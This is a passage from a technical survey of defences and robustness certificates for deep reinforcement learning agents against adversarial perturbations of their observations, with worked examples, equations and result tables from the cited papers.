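An attack during training changes which states and rewards an agent experiences, and the agent has only those rewards to learn from, whereas a classifier receives the correct label for every training image, however badly it has been altered. If an attacker makes Hopper fall within ten steps whatever the agent does, all actions lead to about the same reward, and the training algorithm can't identify the better ones. The agent also never practises the later part of a stride.

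False readings can also make situations that need different actions look the same. Suppose an attacker reports the pole in CartPole as upright both when it leans 1° left and when it leans 1° right. The two cases need pushes in opposite directions, but the agent sees the same numbers, so no response to that reading is right in both.

Schott and colleagues use the example of a narrow bridge to illustrate the problem. On open ground, an agent can recover from a large error in its readings, but on the bridge the same error makes crossing almost impossible, however long the agent trains. If the bridge is the only route to the goal, an attack of fixed size is either too strong for the bridge or too weak to be useful for training elsewhere.

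Their reward-preserving attacks adjust the size of the error to the state. An attack counts as α-reward-preserving if the best policy adapted to it can still earn

$$Q_{\text{attacked}}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{natural}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

Here *Q*\_natural is the best achievable value without an attack, and *Q*\_worst is the best achievable value under the strongest permitted attack. If these are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a value of at least 68 under the attack. On the bridge, even a tiny error may break this limit, so the attacker must keep its errors tiny there.

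Nobody can compute these best policies for a deep network, so Schott and colleagues replace them with a slowly updated copy of the agent. A learned critic estimates the largest error that stays within the limit in each state. The attacker draws the error's size from an exponential distribution scaled so that 1% of draws exceed the estimated maximum. The average draw is about 22% of that maximum, so most attacks in training are mild.

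Schott and colleagues started from a SAC agent that had already practised HalfCheetah for 20 million steps without an attack, and trained it for another 30 million under attack. They compared three ways of setting the attack's ℓ2 size:

- With a fixed size, each agent became robust to errors of about that size, but not to much smaller or larger ones.
- With sizes drawn uniformly at random, the agents were robust over a wider range.
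- With reward-preserving attacks and α = 0.6, the agent earned more than the uniformly trained ones at every size in the main test, and also more when nobody attacked it.

In the appendix, agents trained on errors of one fixed size sometimes did slightly better at that size. Schott and colleagues publish these results as curves, averaged over three training runs on one task. Their strongest test attack takes a single gradient step and does not plan ahead. The largest test error had an ℓ2 size of 0.2, while the ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 that Zhang and colleagues used on HalfCheetah allows an ℓ2 size of up to 0.62. If the two experiments scale the inputs in the same way, Schott and colleagues' test was much easier. The results support adjusting the attack to the state during training, but do not show that the agent would withstand a learned adversary.

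### Penalising abrupt changes in the action

Another approach leaves the training episodes unattacked and changes what the agent optimises. Zhang and colleagues start from the fact that an agent under attack behaves like an ordinary agent with a different policy. If the two policies choose nearly the same actions, their returns should be close. A result by Achiam and colleagues on comparing policies makes this exact, and Zhang and colleagues derive

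$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big]\ \le\ C\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

$$C=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

The left side is the largest loss of value that the optimal adversary can cause from any starting state. *D*\_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

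The bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, *C* is 19,802. In the three-state example from the first section, the agent cannot lose more than 100, so the bound adds information only if no false reading changes an action's probability by more than about half a percentage point. Its main use is to identify a quantity that training should reduce.

The total variation distance is awkward to compute, so Zhang and colleagues replace it for PPO with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which limits it from above:

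$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

As in the MAD attack, the divergence reduces to a weighted squared distance between the two mean actions, here with a factor of one half. This gives the penalty

$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{PPO}}=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

Training minimises PPO's usual loss plus this penalty, weighted by κ. The penalty sums over only the states that the agent visited, but the bound depends on the worst of all possible states. A small penalty in training therefore guarantees nothing about states the agent has not visited.

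DDPG outputs one exact action, so two slightly different outputs do not overlap at all and their total variation distance is 1. To get around this, Zhang and colleagues imagine adding a little random noise of size σ to each action. For small differences, the distance is then proportional to the gap between the two actions, and the penalty becomes

$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{DDPG}}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac1\sigma\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|_2.$$

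The π under the square root is the number 3.14, not the policy. For DQN, a similar penalty keeps the preferred action's Q-value above the others throughout *B(s)*.

Each penalty contains a search for the reading that changes the action most, the same search as in the MAD attack. Zhang and colleagues solve it either with noisy gradient steps, which may miss the worst reading, or with convex relaxation. Convex relaxation computes and minimises an upper limit on the change, so it cannot underestimate the effect of the worst reading.

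Reducing the penalty can weaken the agent's response to real changes in state. For the CartPole agent that sets its force to *w·x*, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 can shift the force by 0.26. If the force has a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty at each state is ½(0.26/0.5)² ≈ 0.135. Halving all four weights cuts the penalty to a quarter of that, but it also halves the agent's push when the pole really leans, because the policy responds to a change of 0.05 in the same way whether it is real or adversarial.

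### What the penalty achieved

The table gives the natural return and the return under the most damaging of the five attacks in the 2020 paper. The penalised agents used noisy gradient steps.

| Task | Ordinary PPO, natural | Ordinary PPO, attacked | Penalised PPO, natural | Penalised PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
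| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

On Humanoid, the attack removed 83% of the ordinary agent's return but only 8% of the penalised agent's. The penalty helped far less on Hopper, where the penalised agent still lost 60% of its return. MAD alone lowered that agent's return only to 2,997, but Robust Sarsa lowered it to 1,403. The penalty trains the agent to avoid large changes in its action, so it works best against attacks such as MAD that maximise those changes. An attacker can still do damage by finding small changes that reduce the return.

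Training runs vary so much that a single agent's results could be luck. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the training at least 15 times per task, and most penalised agents did better under attack than the ordinary ones.

The penalty also helped DDPG agents. With noisy gradient steps, it raised the return under attack from 142 to 2,007 on Ant and from 606 to 1,609 on Hopper. On InvertedPendulum, agents trained with gradient steps averaged 423 under attack, while agents trained with convex relaxation kept the full 1,000. The gradient search may miss some harmful readings during training, which an attacker can then find.

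In Humanoid, the penalised agent earned more than the ordinary one even without an attack, but this doesn't happen in every environment. In the 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that penalised agents earned 3,632 on HalfCheetah without an attack, about half of the ordinary agent's 7,117. These agents ran slowly, but the strongest attack lowered their return only to 3,028. Increasing κ did not solve the problem on Hopper either, where the return without an attack was only 1,436 at κ = 1.

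### Why there may be no best policy

In an ordinary Markov decision process, at least one policy is best from every starting state, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. Zhang and colleagues prove that both properties can fail when an adversary alters the readings.

The proof uses the three-state example. The agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and the adversary can report any state to the agent. The table gives the value of each memoryless policy under the worst-case adversary.

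| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Any of the six other deterministic policies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the eight deterministic policies react to the reading, which lets the adversary induce the wrong action every time. No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss from all three starting states, so randomness can help.

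No random policy is best from every state either. To match the value of 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must always stay, because otherwise the adversary could show it the reading that makes it move. But always staying earns nothing from state 1, where the coin toss has a value of 50.

The theorem rules out only a policy that is best from every state, so a designer can still use robust training to look for the policy with the highest average value over the states in which the task usually starts. If the task is equally likely to start in each of the three states, always staying averages 67 and the coin toss averages 50.

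Memory can remove the conflict. If the agent knows that it starts in state 1 and can count its steps, it can move on once and then stay forever, which earns a reward of 1 at every step whatever the adversary reports. A memoryless policy cannot do this, because the adversary can make the first step and the hundredth look identical.

The 2021 paper gives a more general reason to give the agent memory. If the adversary's method is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which acting well usually requires the history of readings and actions. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the small grid where their adversary had repeatedly driven an agent into a trap. A solver for these problems found a controller with eight internal memory states, which almost eliminated the adversary's effect. The adversary did not adapt to this controller, so an adversary that did might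 still have beaten it.

### Training against an adversary that also learns

Exact solvers cannot handle a simulated robot, so Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of learned adversary that they use for attacks. Their method is ATLA, alternating training with learned adversaries. It repeats two steps:

1. The adversary's network stays fixed while the agent practises on false readings and updates its policy with PPO.
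2. The agent's network stays fixed while the adversary practises lowering the agent's return and updates its own policy with PPO.

The agent's policy and critic both learn from the false readings, which worked better than training them on the true ones. Zhang and colleagues give the agent memory with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a summary of earlier inputs from one step to the next.

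ATLA starts with both the agent and the adversary untrained, instead of using a ready-made attack at every step from the start. The adversary's early perturbations are close to random, which may give the agent time to learn to walk. Training takes five million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, instead of the usual two million.

The table compares the defences at the ℓ∞ budgets given earlier. Each cell shows the natural return, then the return under the most damaging of six attacks.

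| Defence | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Training under the critic attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Memory only | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
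| ATLA without memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory alone helps little, since training without an attacker gives the agent no reason to use its memory against one. Memory does help ATLA on all four tasks, and adding the smoothness penalty gives the highest return under attack on each. The combination works especially well on Ant, where ATLA with memory reaches a return of 716 under attack, the penalty alone reaches 2,511, and all three together reach 3,765. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty and ATLA repair different weaknesses, with the penalty making the network less sensitive to its inputs and ATLA improving the agent's plan.

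The paper's text says that ATLA without memory outperforms the smoothness penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but its table shows that the penalty did better on both. ATLA beat the penalty on these tasks only when it had memory.

The result can also depend on when training stops. On Hopper, an agent with the full combination scored 3,181 under the Robust Sarsa attack after 80% of its training, but only 2,244 at the end.

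### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training a second network costs time, and the defence may be only as good as the adversary it produces. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid this with WocaR-RL, or worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning. The agent learns an extra critic, which estimates the value of an action if an attacker interferes at every later step:

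$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here *A(s′)* contains every action that the policy would take for some reading in *B(s′)*. The method finds these actions by computing bounds on the network's output, so it doesn't have to search for a harmful reading. It then trains the policy to raise both its ordinary value and this worst-case value.

The delivery robot from the earlier example shows how this differs from a smoothness penalty. If a permitted error can send the robot down the riverside path, the worst-case value at the junction is 0. The robot can raise that value by learning to take the road for every permitted reading, or by choosing a route that avoids the junction. A smoothness penalty only encourages the robot to act consistently across permitted readings, and it penalises a harmless change of action as heavily as a dangerous one.

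If the limits on the network's output include actions that no permitted reading would cause, the estimate is too pessimistic and the agent may avoid a good route. The estimate is also not a proof, because the extra critic is itself a trained network and can be wrong. Liang and colleagues report strong results under several attacks, using fewer training resources than earlier methods.

### The attack can change the ranking

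How good a defence looks depends on which attacks it is tested against. The table shows two of the defended Hopper agents from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments.

| Defence | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Training under the critic attack | 2,265 | 1,395 | 1,219 | 291 |

In the tests up to and including Robust Sarsa, the agent trained under the critic attack had a higher worst return (1,219) than the agent trained with the smoothness penalty (1,130). The learned adversary then reduced the critic-attack agent's return to 291, while the smoothness-penalty agent still scored 1,076. That agent's drop from 1,130 to 1,076 is too small to matter, because the lower figure has a standard deviation of 791 over 50 episodes.

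The learned adversary made the HalfCheetah agent with memory and no other defence run backwards, for a return of −886. The same agent earned 2,899 under Robust Sarsa, which on its own would suggest that memory was a moderately successful defence.

On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the Robust Sarsa attack did more harm than the learned adversary to the agents with the full combination. These agents had trained against a learned adversary, which may have made them better at resisting that kind of attack than others. Testing a defence only with the attack used in its training could therefore make it look stronger than it is.

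To find damaging attacks, Zhang and colleagues trained, for each agent, 30 critics for Robust Sarsa and between 100 and 200 adversaries, and reported the lowest return. PA-AD later reduced an undefended Ant agent's return much further, so the defended agents' worst-case returns may also be lower than those in the table.

### Filtering the readings

Retraining is sometimes impractical, for example when a company buys a finished controller. The benchmark by Mohan and colleagues tests defences that leave the policy alone and change only the readings it receives:

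- Smoothing over time replaces each reading with the mean of the last three.
- Median smoothing uses the median of the last five readings for each input.
- Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 partly drowns out the attacker's change.
- Feature squeezing, a method borrowed from images, rounds each input to one of 16 levels.
- Outlier clipping pulls back any value that lies too far from the recent median.
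- A detector looks for suspicious readings and replaces them with the last one it accepted.

Mohan and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents on LunarLander and on highway-v0, a simulated driving task. They tested the six agents under four attack settings (FGSM, PGD, JSMA and no attack) and eight defence settings, running 600 episodes for each of the 192 configurations. They scored each configuration as in the earlier comparison of attacks, so a score of 1 means no loss relative to the unattacked, undefended agent. On LunarLander, the DQN and SAC agents scored as follows.

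| Defence | DQN, FGSM | DQN, PGD | DQN, JSMA | SAC, FGSM | SAC, PGD | SAC, JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Mean of three readings | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.885 | 0.970 | 0.752 | 0.837 |
| Median of five readings | 0.794 | 0.847 | 0.886 | 0.968 | 0.656 | 0.819 |
| Random noise | 0.728 | 0.804 | 0.813 | 0.827 | 0.556 | 0.663 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.547 | 0.429 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.346 | 0.285 |
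| Outlier clipping | −0.453 | −0.467 | −0.499 | −0.862 | −0.846 | −0.851 |
| Detector | −2.018 | −2.019 | −2.027 | −0.633 | −0.634 | −0.737 |

On highway-v0, the attacks alone hardly lowered the scores, but some of the defences did.

| Defence | DQN, FGSM | DQN, PGD | DQN, JSMA | SAC, FGSM | SAC, PGD | SAC, JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
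| Mean of three readings | 0.964 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.541 | 0.530 | 0.547 |
| Median of five readings | 0.953 | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| Random noise | 0.965 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.003 | 1.002 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.933 | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| Outlier clipping | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.984 | 0.318 | 0.302 | 0.314 |
| Detector | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.153 | 0.170 | 0.166 |

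Smoothing over time is the best defence on LunarLander. It raises the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, which recovers about 40% of the score lost to the attack. Its other gains on LunarLander are at most 0.035, and it lowers the DQN agent's score under JSMA.

Smoothing nearly halves the SAC agent's score on highway-v0, where the attacks did no harm, despite the abstract's claim that it "consistently achieves strong performance". The cause may be delay, since the mean of three readings from a steadily moving car gives the car's position one step earlier. This matters for the SAC agent because it steers directly. The DQN agent chooses from a short list of manoeuvres, so it may need less precise timing.

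Feature squeezing does more harm on LunarLander than any of the attacks. It rounds each input to one of 16 levels. For an input that runs from −1 to 1, the levels are 0.133 apart, so rounding can change the value by up to 0.067, which is more than the largest attack budget of 0.05. A photograph with 16 levels of brightness is still easy to recognise, but the LunarLander agent has to distinguish a slow descent from a slightly faster one.

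Outlier clipping and the detector bring every LunarLander score below zero. With the detector, the DQN agent scores almost the same under all three attacks, between −2.018 and −2.027, so the detector itself probably causes the crashes. The scores of defended agents without an attack would settle the question, but Mohan and colleagues do not report them.

The contact flags may be part of the problem. During flight, every recent reading of a flag is 0, so its median and usual deviation from the median are both 0. When a leg touches the ground, a rule based on that deviation treats the correct value of 1 as an extreme outlier and changes it back to 0, unless the software exempts the flags. Similarly, if the detector compares new readings only with those it has already accepted, one false alarm can leave the agent stuck with an old reading while the lander keeps falling.

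The PPO agents add little to the comparison. On LunarLander, the poorly trained agent mentioned earlier scores above 1 in most settings. On highway-v0, the PPO agent scores exactly 1.000 under every reported combination of attack and defence. The simplest explanation is that it takes the same action whatever its input, which would make its robustness worthless.

These tests also favour the filters, because Mohan and colleagues' software gives the attacker access to the policy but not to the filter in front of it. An attacker who knew about the averaging could shift three readings in a row by the same amount, which would shift the mean by that amount too. None of the attacks is planned over several steps, so the measured gains from smoothing are upper estimates of the gains against a well-informed attacker.

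A trained filter can use more information than a fixed rule. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) combine a detector with a denoiser, a network that estimates the true reading from a suspicious one. The agent can act on this estimate instead of an old reading, as it does with Mohan and colleagues' detector. The method leaves the policy unchanged, and training does not need episodes under attack, which makes it safer on a physical machine. Xiong and colleagues tested the method on continuous control tasks with four known attacks and report results comparable to those of adversarial training.

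The denoiser can help only if the detector raises an alarm or the denoiser also corrects readings that look normal. Illusory attacks, described in the previous section, rarely set off the detector that Franzmeyer and colleagues used. This kind of denoiser therefore needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works and plans around it.

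## What can be proved about a policy's robustness?

Attacks can show that an agent is vulnerable, but an agent that survives them may still be unsafe. For example, only the last of five attacks defeated the InvertedPendulum agent. Similarly, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* cites a study in which stronger attacks broke 13 published defences for image classifiers. To rule out every attack within a budget, a defender needs a certificate, a proof that covers all the readings in *B(s)*, including those that no known attack would find.

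Nie and colleagues report that two agents performed almost the same under attack on the Atari game Pong. Both kept the perfect score of 21 when PGD changed each pixel by up to 3/255, and both lost heavily at 5/255. Certificates at 1/255 covered all the actions of the agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty, but none of the actions of the agent with ordinary training. The method could not rule out a successful attack at 1/255 on the second agent, which does not mean that such an attack exists.

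### One action or a whole episode

An action certificate proves that the policy takes the same action for every reading in *B(s)*. A return certificate proves that the return stays above a stated amount whatever the attacker does during the episode.

If every action in a run is certified, an attacker cannot change the run's return. The attacker cannot change the first action, so the second state is unchanged, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

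The argument fails at the first step that has no certificate. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that a single such step can make the guarantee on the return useless or impractical to compute. Suppose certificates cover 99% of the actions in a 500-step CartPole episode. At each of the other five steps, the attacker may be able to reverse the push, which would already allow 32 possible episodes. Most of them pass through states the original run never visited, where more certificates may fail.

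Researchers often report the action certification rate, the share of actions in unattacked runs that no permitted perturbation of the input can change. Even when the rate is 99%, the uncertified actions may include the few that determine the episode's outcome.

For an agent that outputs torques, a proof can usually give only a range, for instance that a knee torque stays between 0.31 and 0.38. It does not show whether the robot stays upright throughout that range.

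### Sending intervals through a network

Bound propagation is the basic tool for action certificates. Suppose an invented network reads two normalised inputs, the pole's angle *x*₁ and its angular velocity *x*₂, and computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad Q_{\text{right}}=h_1+h_2,\quad Q_{\text{left}}=0.65-h_1.$$

The two hidden units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace negative values with zero. For the reading (0.3, 0.2), the scores are 0.6 for right and 0.15 for left, so the policy pushes right.

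We replace each input with an interval that covers every reading within an ℓ∞ budget, then work out the lowest and highest value of each quantity computed from the inputs.

| Quantity | No attack | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| *x*₂ | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| *h*₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| *h*₂ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
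| Score for right | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Score for left | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | −0.05 to 0.35 |

At a budget of 0.05, the lowest possible score for right (0.4) is above the highest possible score for left (0.25). No permitted reading can change the push, so we have an action certificate. At a budget of 0.1, the two intervals overlap, and the method can't determine whether a permitted reading could change the push.

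The overlap occurs because interval propagation treats the two hidden units as independent, although they receive the same inputs. The score for right can be 0.3 only if *h*₁ is 0.3 and *h*₂ is 0. But *h*₁ is 0.3 only at the reading (0.2, 0.1), where *h*₂ is 0.1.

### Tighter bounds and exact answers

A linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs by bounding each hidden unit with straight lines. At a budget of 0.1, the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is always positive, so *h*₁ equals it exactly. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, so *h*₂ may be on or off. One common relaxation bounds such a unit from below with a line of slope 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, which gives

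$$Q_{\text{right}}-Q_{\text{left}}=2h_1+h_2-0.65\ \ge\ 2(x_1+x_2)+0.75(x_1-x_2)-0.65=2.75x_1+1.25x_2-0.65.$$

This has a minimum of 0.025, reached when both inputs are at their lowest, (0.2, 0.1). Right therefore always scores higher, and the relaxation certifies the push, which the intervals could not do.

An exact method checks the cases where *h*₂ is on and off separately. If *h*₂ is on, right leads by 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.65, which is at least 0.05. If it is off, *x*₂ must be at least as large as *x*₁, and the lead is at least 0.15. The true minimum lead is therefore 0.05.

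| Method | Smallest lead for right at budget 0.1 | Budget below which it certifies the push |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.05 | 0.0875 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.025 | 0.106 |
| Exact | 0.05 | 0.1125 |

Above 0.1125 an attack exists, which lowers both inputs by the full budget.

Exact verification becomes slow because each undecided unit doubles the number of cases. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) note in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is NP-complete. No known method therefore avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Their CartPole network has two layers of four units and so at most 256 cases, while their collision-avoidance network has two layers of 64 units and up to 2¹²⁸ cases. In practice, many units are decided when the allowed perturbation is small, and solvers can discard many of the remaining cases early.

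Robustness is also easier to prove when the policy has few inputs. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space. With four inputs, as in CartPole, 64 such boundaries divide the space into at most 679,121 regions, although 64 units have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ conceivable on/off combinations. A solver that works region by region therefore has far fewer cases to check for a CartPole agent than for an agent with hundreds of inputs.

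### CARRL

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the bounds to choose an action, rather than only to check whether an action is certified. Their method, CARRL, works on a DQN agent already trained in the ordinary way. For each action, CARRL computes a guaranteed lower bound on the Q-value over all states within the perturbation budget of the reading, since the true state must be one of them. It then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

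Suppose a robot can pass a pedestrian on either side. The network's Q-value is 0.9 for the left, with bounds of 0.2 and 0.95, and 0.8 for the right, with bounds of 0.6 and 0.85. An ordinary DQN agent goes left, while CARRL goes right because its lower bound is higher there (0.6 rather than 0.2). Whatever the true state is, the Q-value for going right is at most 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35 below the best one.

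In the 2019 experiments, uniform noise of 0.25 on every CartPole input reduced the return from 199 to 141, out of a maximum of 200. CARRL with a budget of 0.05 raised the return to 180. The noise was larger than the budget, so this improvement was not guaranteed.

Everett and colleagues later tested a one-step gradient attack on CartPole. With an attack budget of 0.075, the ordinary agent's return fell from 200 to 105. CARRL with a budget of 0.1 restored it to 200. The attack targeted the ordinary DQN rule, so an attack designed against CARRL might do more harm.

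Their method allows a separate budget for each input, but in CartPole they used the same number for all four inputs. They do not mention normalising them. If the inputs were not normalised, a budget of 0.075 would allow a 4.3° change in the pole angle, over a third of the tilt that ends an episode.

The collision-avoidance task uses separate budgets. A simulated robot moves at 1 m/s and chooses among 11 heading changes to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The attack and the defence apply only to the two inputs for the other agent's position. Larger CARRL budgets led to fewer collisions, and reward rose until the budget reached about 0.1. Reward dropped sharply above about 0.2 because the robot became too cautious. At a budget of 2.0, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even with accurate readings.

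Some of this caution comes from loose bounds, which widen quickly as the budget grows. The robot's evasive moves also take it into situations that were rare in the network's training, where its Q-values are unreliable. Tighter bounds made little difference at small budgets. When Everett and colleagues replaced their fast relaxation with a slower, tighter one, the robot chose the same action more than 99% of the time for budgets below 0.1. With the fast relaxation, a decision took 0.68 milliseconds on CartPole and 1.85 on collision avoidance, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 for the ordinary agents.

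CARRL's guarantee covers the network's Q-values, not the return. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal values, but acknowledge that real networks do not converge to them exactly. Even optimal Q-values are calculated as if all readings after the current step will be accurate, so they can be too high for an action that leaves the agent vulnerable to later attacks.

### Training a network on its own bounds

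Ordinary training does nothing to keep the intervals narrow. RADIAL, the method in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, adds a penalty when the score interval of the chosen action overlaps those of other actions. The penalty gives more weight to overlaps between actions with very different Q-values, because confusing two equally good actions does no harm. It also applies when the intervals don't overlap but the gap between them is less than half the difference between the two actions' scores.

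In the two-input network, right leads left by 0.45, so the required margin is 0.225. At a budget of 0.1, the intervals overlap by 0.05, and the penalty is 0.45 × (0.05 + 0.225) ≈ 0.124. Training can reduce the penalty by changing the weights until the intervals separate. This penalty works only for discrete actions. For agents with continuous actions, RADIAL minimises an upper bound on PPO's training loss under attack.

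Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" for such methods because training on these bounds gives no certificate for states the agent has not seen. They also propose a test, Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which uses the bounds to list the actions an attacker might cause at each step and then takes the one the policy rates lowest. Because the test does not plan ahead, it estimates the worst return but does not prove it.

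### SortRL: reading the radius off the scores

In an ordinary network, the gap between the two best scores is not a reliable measure of robustness, because doubling every score doubles the gap without making any decision harder to change. Nie and colleagues' SortRL avoids this problem by using a network in which no score can change by more than ε if no input changes by more than ε.

Each unit in the network adds an offset to each of its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum. Training adjusts only the offsets. With the setting Nie and colleagues use, the weights are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on, and always add up to less than 1. A unit's output therefore can't change by more than the largest change in any of its inputs, and the same limit holds when layers of these units are stacked.

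Let *a\** be the best action in state *s*, let *b* be any other action, and let *m* be the gap between the two best scores. For any reading *ŝ* within ε of *s*,

$$g_{a^*}(\hat s)\ \ge\ g_{a^*}(s)-\varepsilon,\qquad g_b(\hat s)\ \le\ g_b(s)+\varepsilon,$$

$$\text{so}\quad g_{a^*}(\hat s)-g_b(\hat s)\ \ge\ m-2\varepsilon,\quad\text{which is positive whenever }\varepsilon<m/2.$$

Half the gap is therefore a certified radius. Suppose a LunarLander agent scores its main engine at 0.42, its left engine at 0.30, doing nothing at 0.11 and its right engine at −0.05. The gap between the top two scores is 0.12, so no attack that changes each of the eight inputs by less than 0.06 can alter the decision. If each input changes by at most 0.05, the main engine still scores at least 0.37 and the left engine at most 0.35.

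The same rule would be wrong for the two-input network above. Half its gap is 0.225, but an attack succeeds just above 0.1125 because each of its scores can change twice as fast as the inputs.

SortRL learns by imitating an ordinary PPO agent. Nie and colleagues recorded 50,000 states and the agent's actions on each of four tasks: CartPole, Acrobot, Mountain Car and LunarLander. They trained the new network to copy those actions and to widen the gap between its two highest action scores. Under a ten-step PGD attack on normalised inputs, SortRL generally kept more of its return than the PPO agent, especially at budgets above 0.1. Without an attack, its return was slightly lower than the PPO agent's on Mountain Car and LunarLander.

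Nie and colleagues report their classic-control results as curves of return under attack. They give action certification rates only for Atari games, where SortRL certified more than 99.6% of actions at a perturbation size of 1/255. The classic-control results therefore show only that SortRL resists one attack that does not plan ahead, even though certificates are easy to compute for its network.

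### Certificates based on random noise

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's structure. The defender adds random noise to the reading and studies the policy's average behaviour. A small attack shifts the distribution of noisy readings only slightly, so it can change the average only slightly.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, apply this to agents that choose actions by Q-value. They average each Q-value over normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ on every input. If the averages for the two best actions are *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, and all values lie between *V*\_min and *V*\_max, no change with an ℓ2 size up to

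$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{Q_1-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{Q_2-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

can alter the action. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In CartPole, one wrong push usually costs little, so the two Q-values can be close. If they are 95 and 94 on a range from 0 to 100, noise of σ = 0.1 gives a certified radius of only about 0.0045. More noise makes the average smoother but also brings the two values closer together.

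Wu and colleagues estimate the range of Q-values from a large set of states and clip outputs to that range. They also estimate the averages from a finite number of noise samples, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level.

CROP also certifies the return against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget at each step. One of its methods adds noise throughout the episode and bounds the mean or a percentile of the return. Another smooths each state separately and searches for an absolute lower bound. Wu and colleagues tested nine robust training methods on CartPole, a driving task and two Atari games, and reported that the bounds were often close to the returns they measured under attack.

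Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, gives the attacker one total budget for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|_2^2+\|\delta_2\|_2^2+\dots}\ \le\ B.$$

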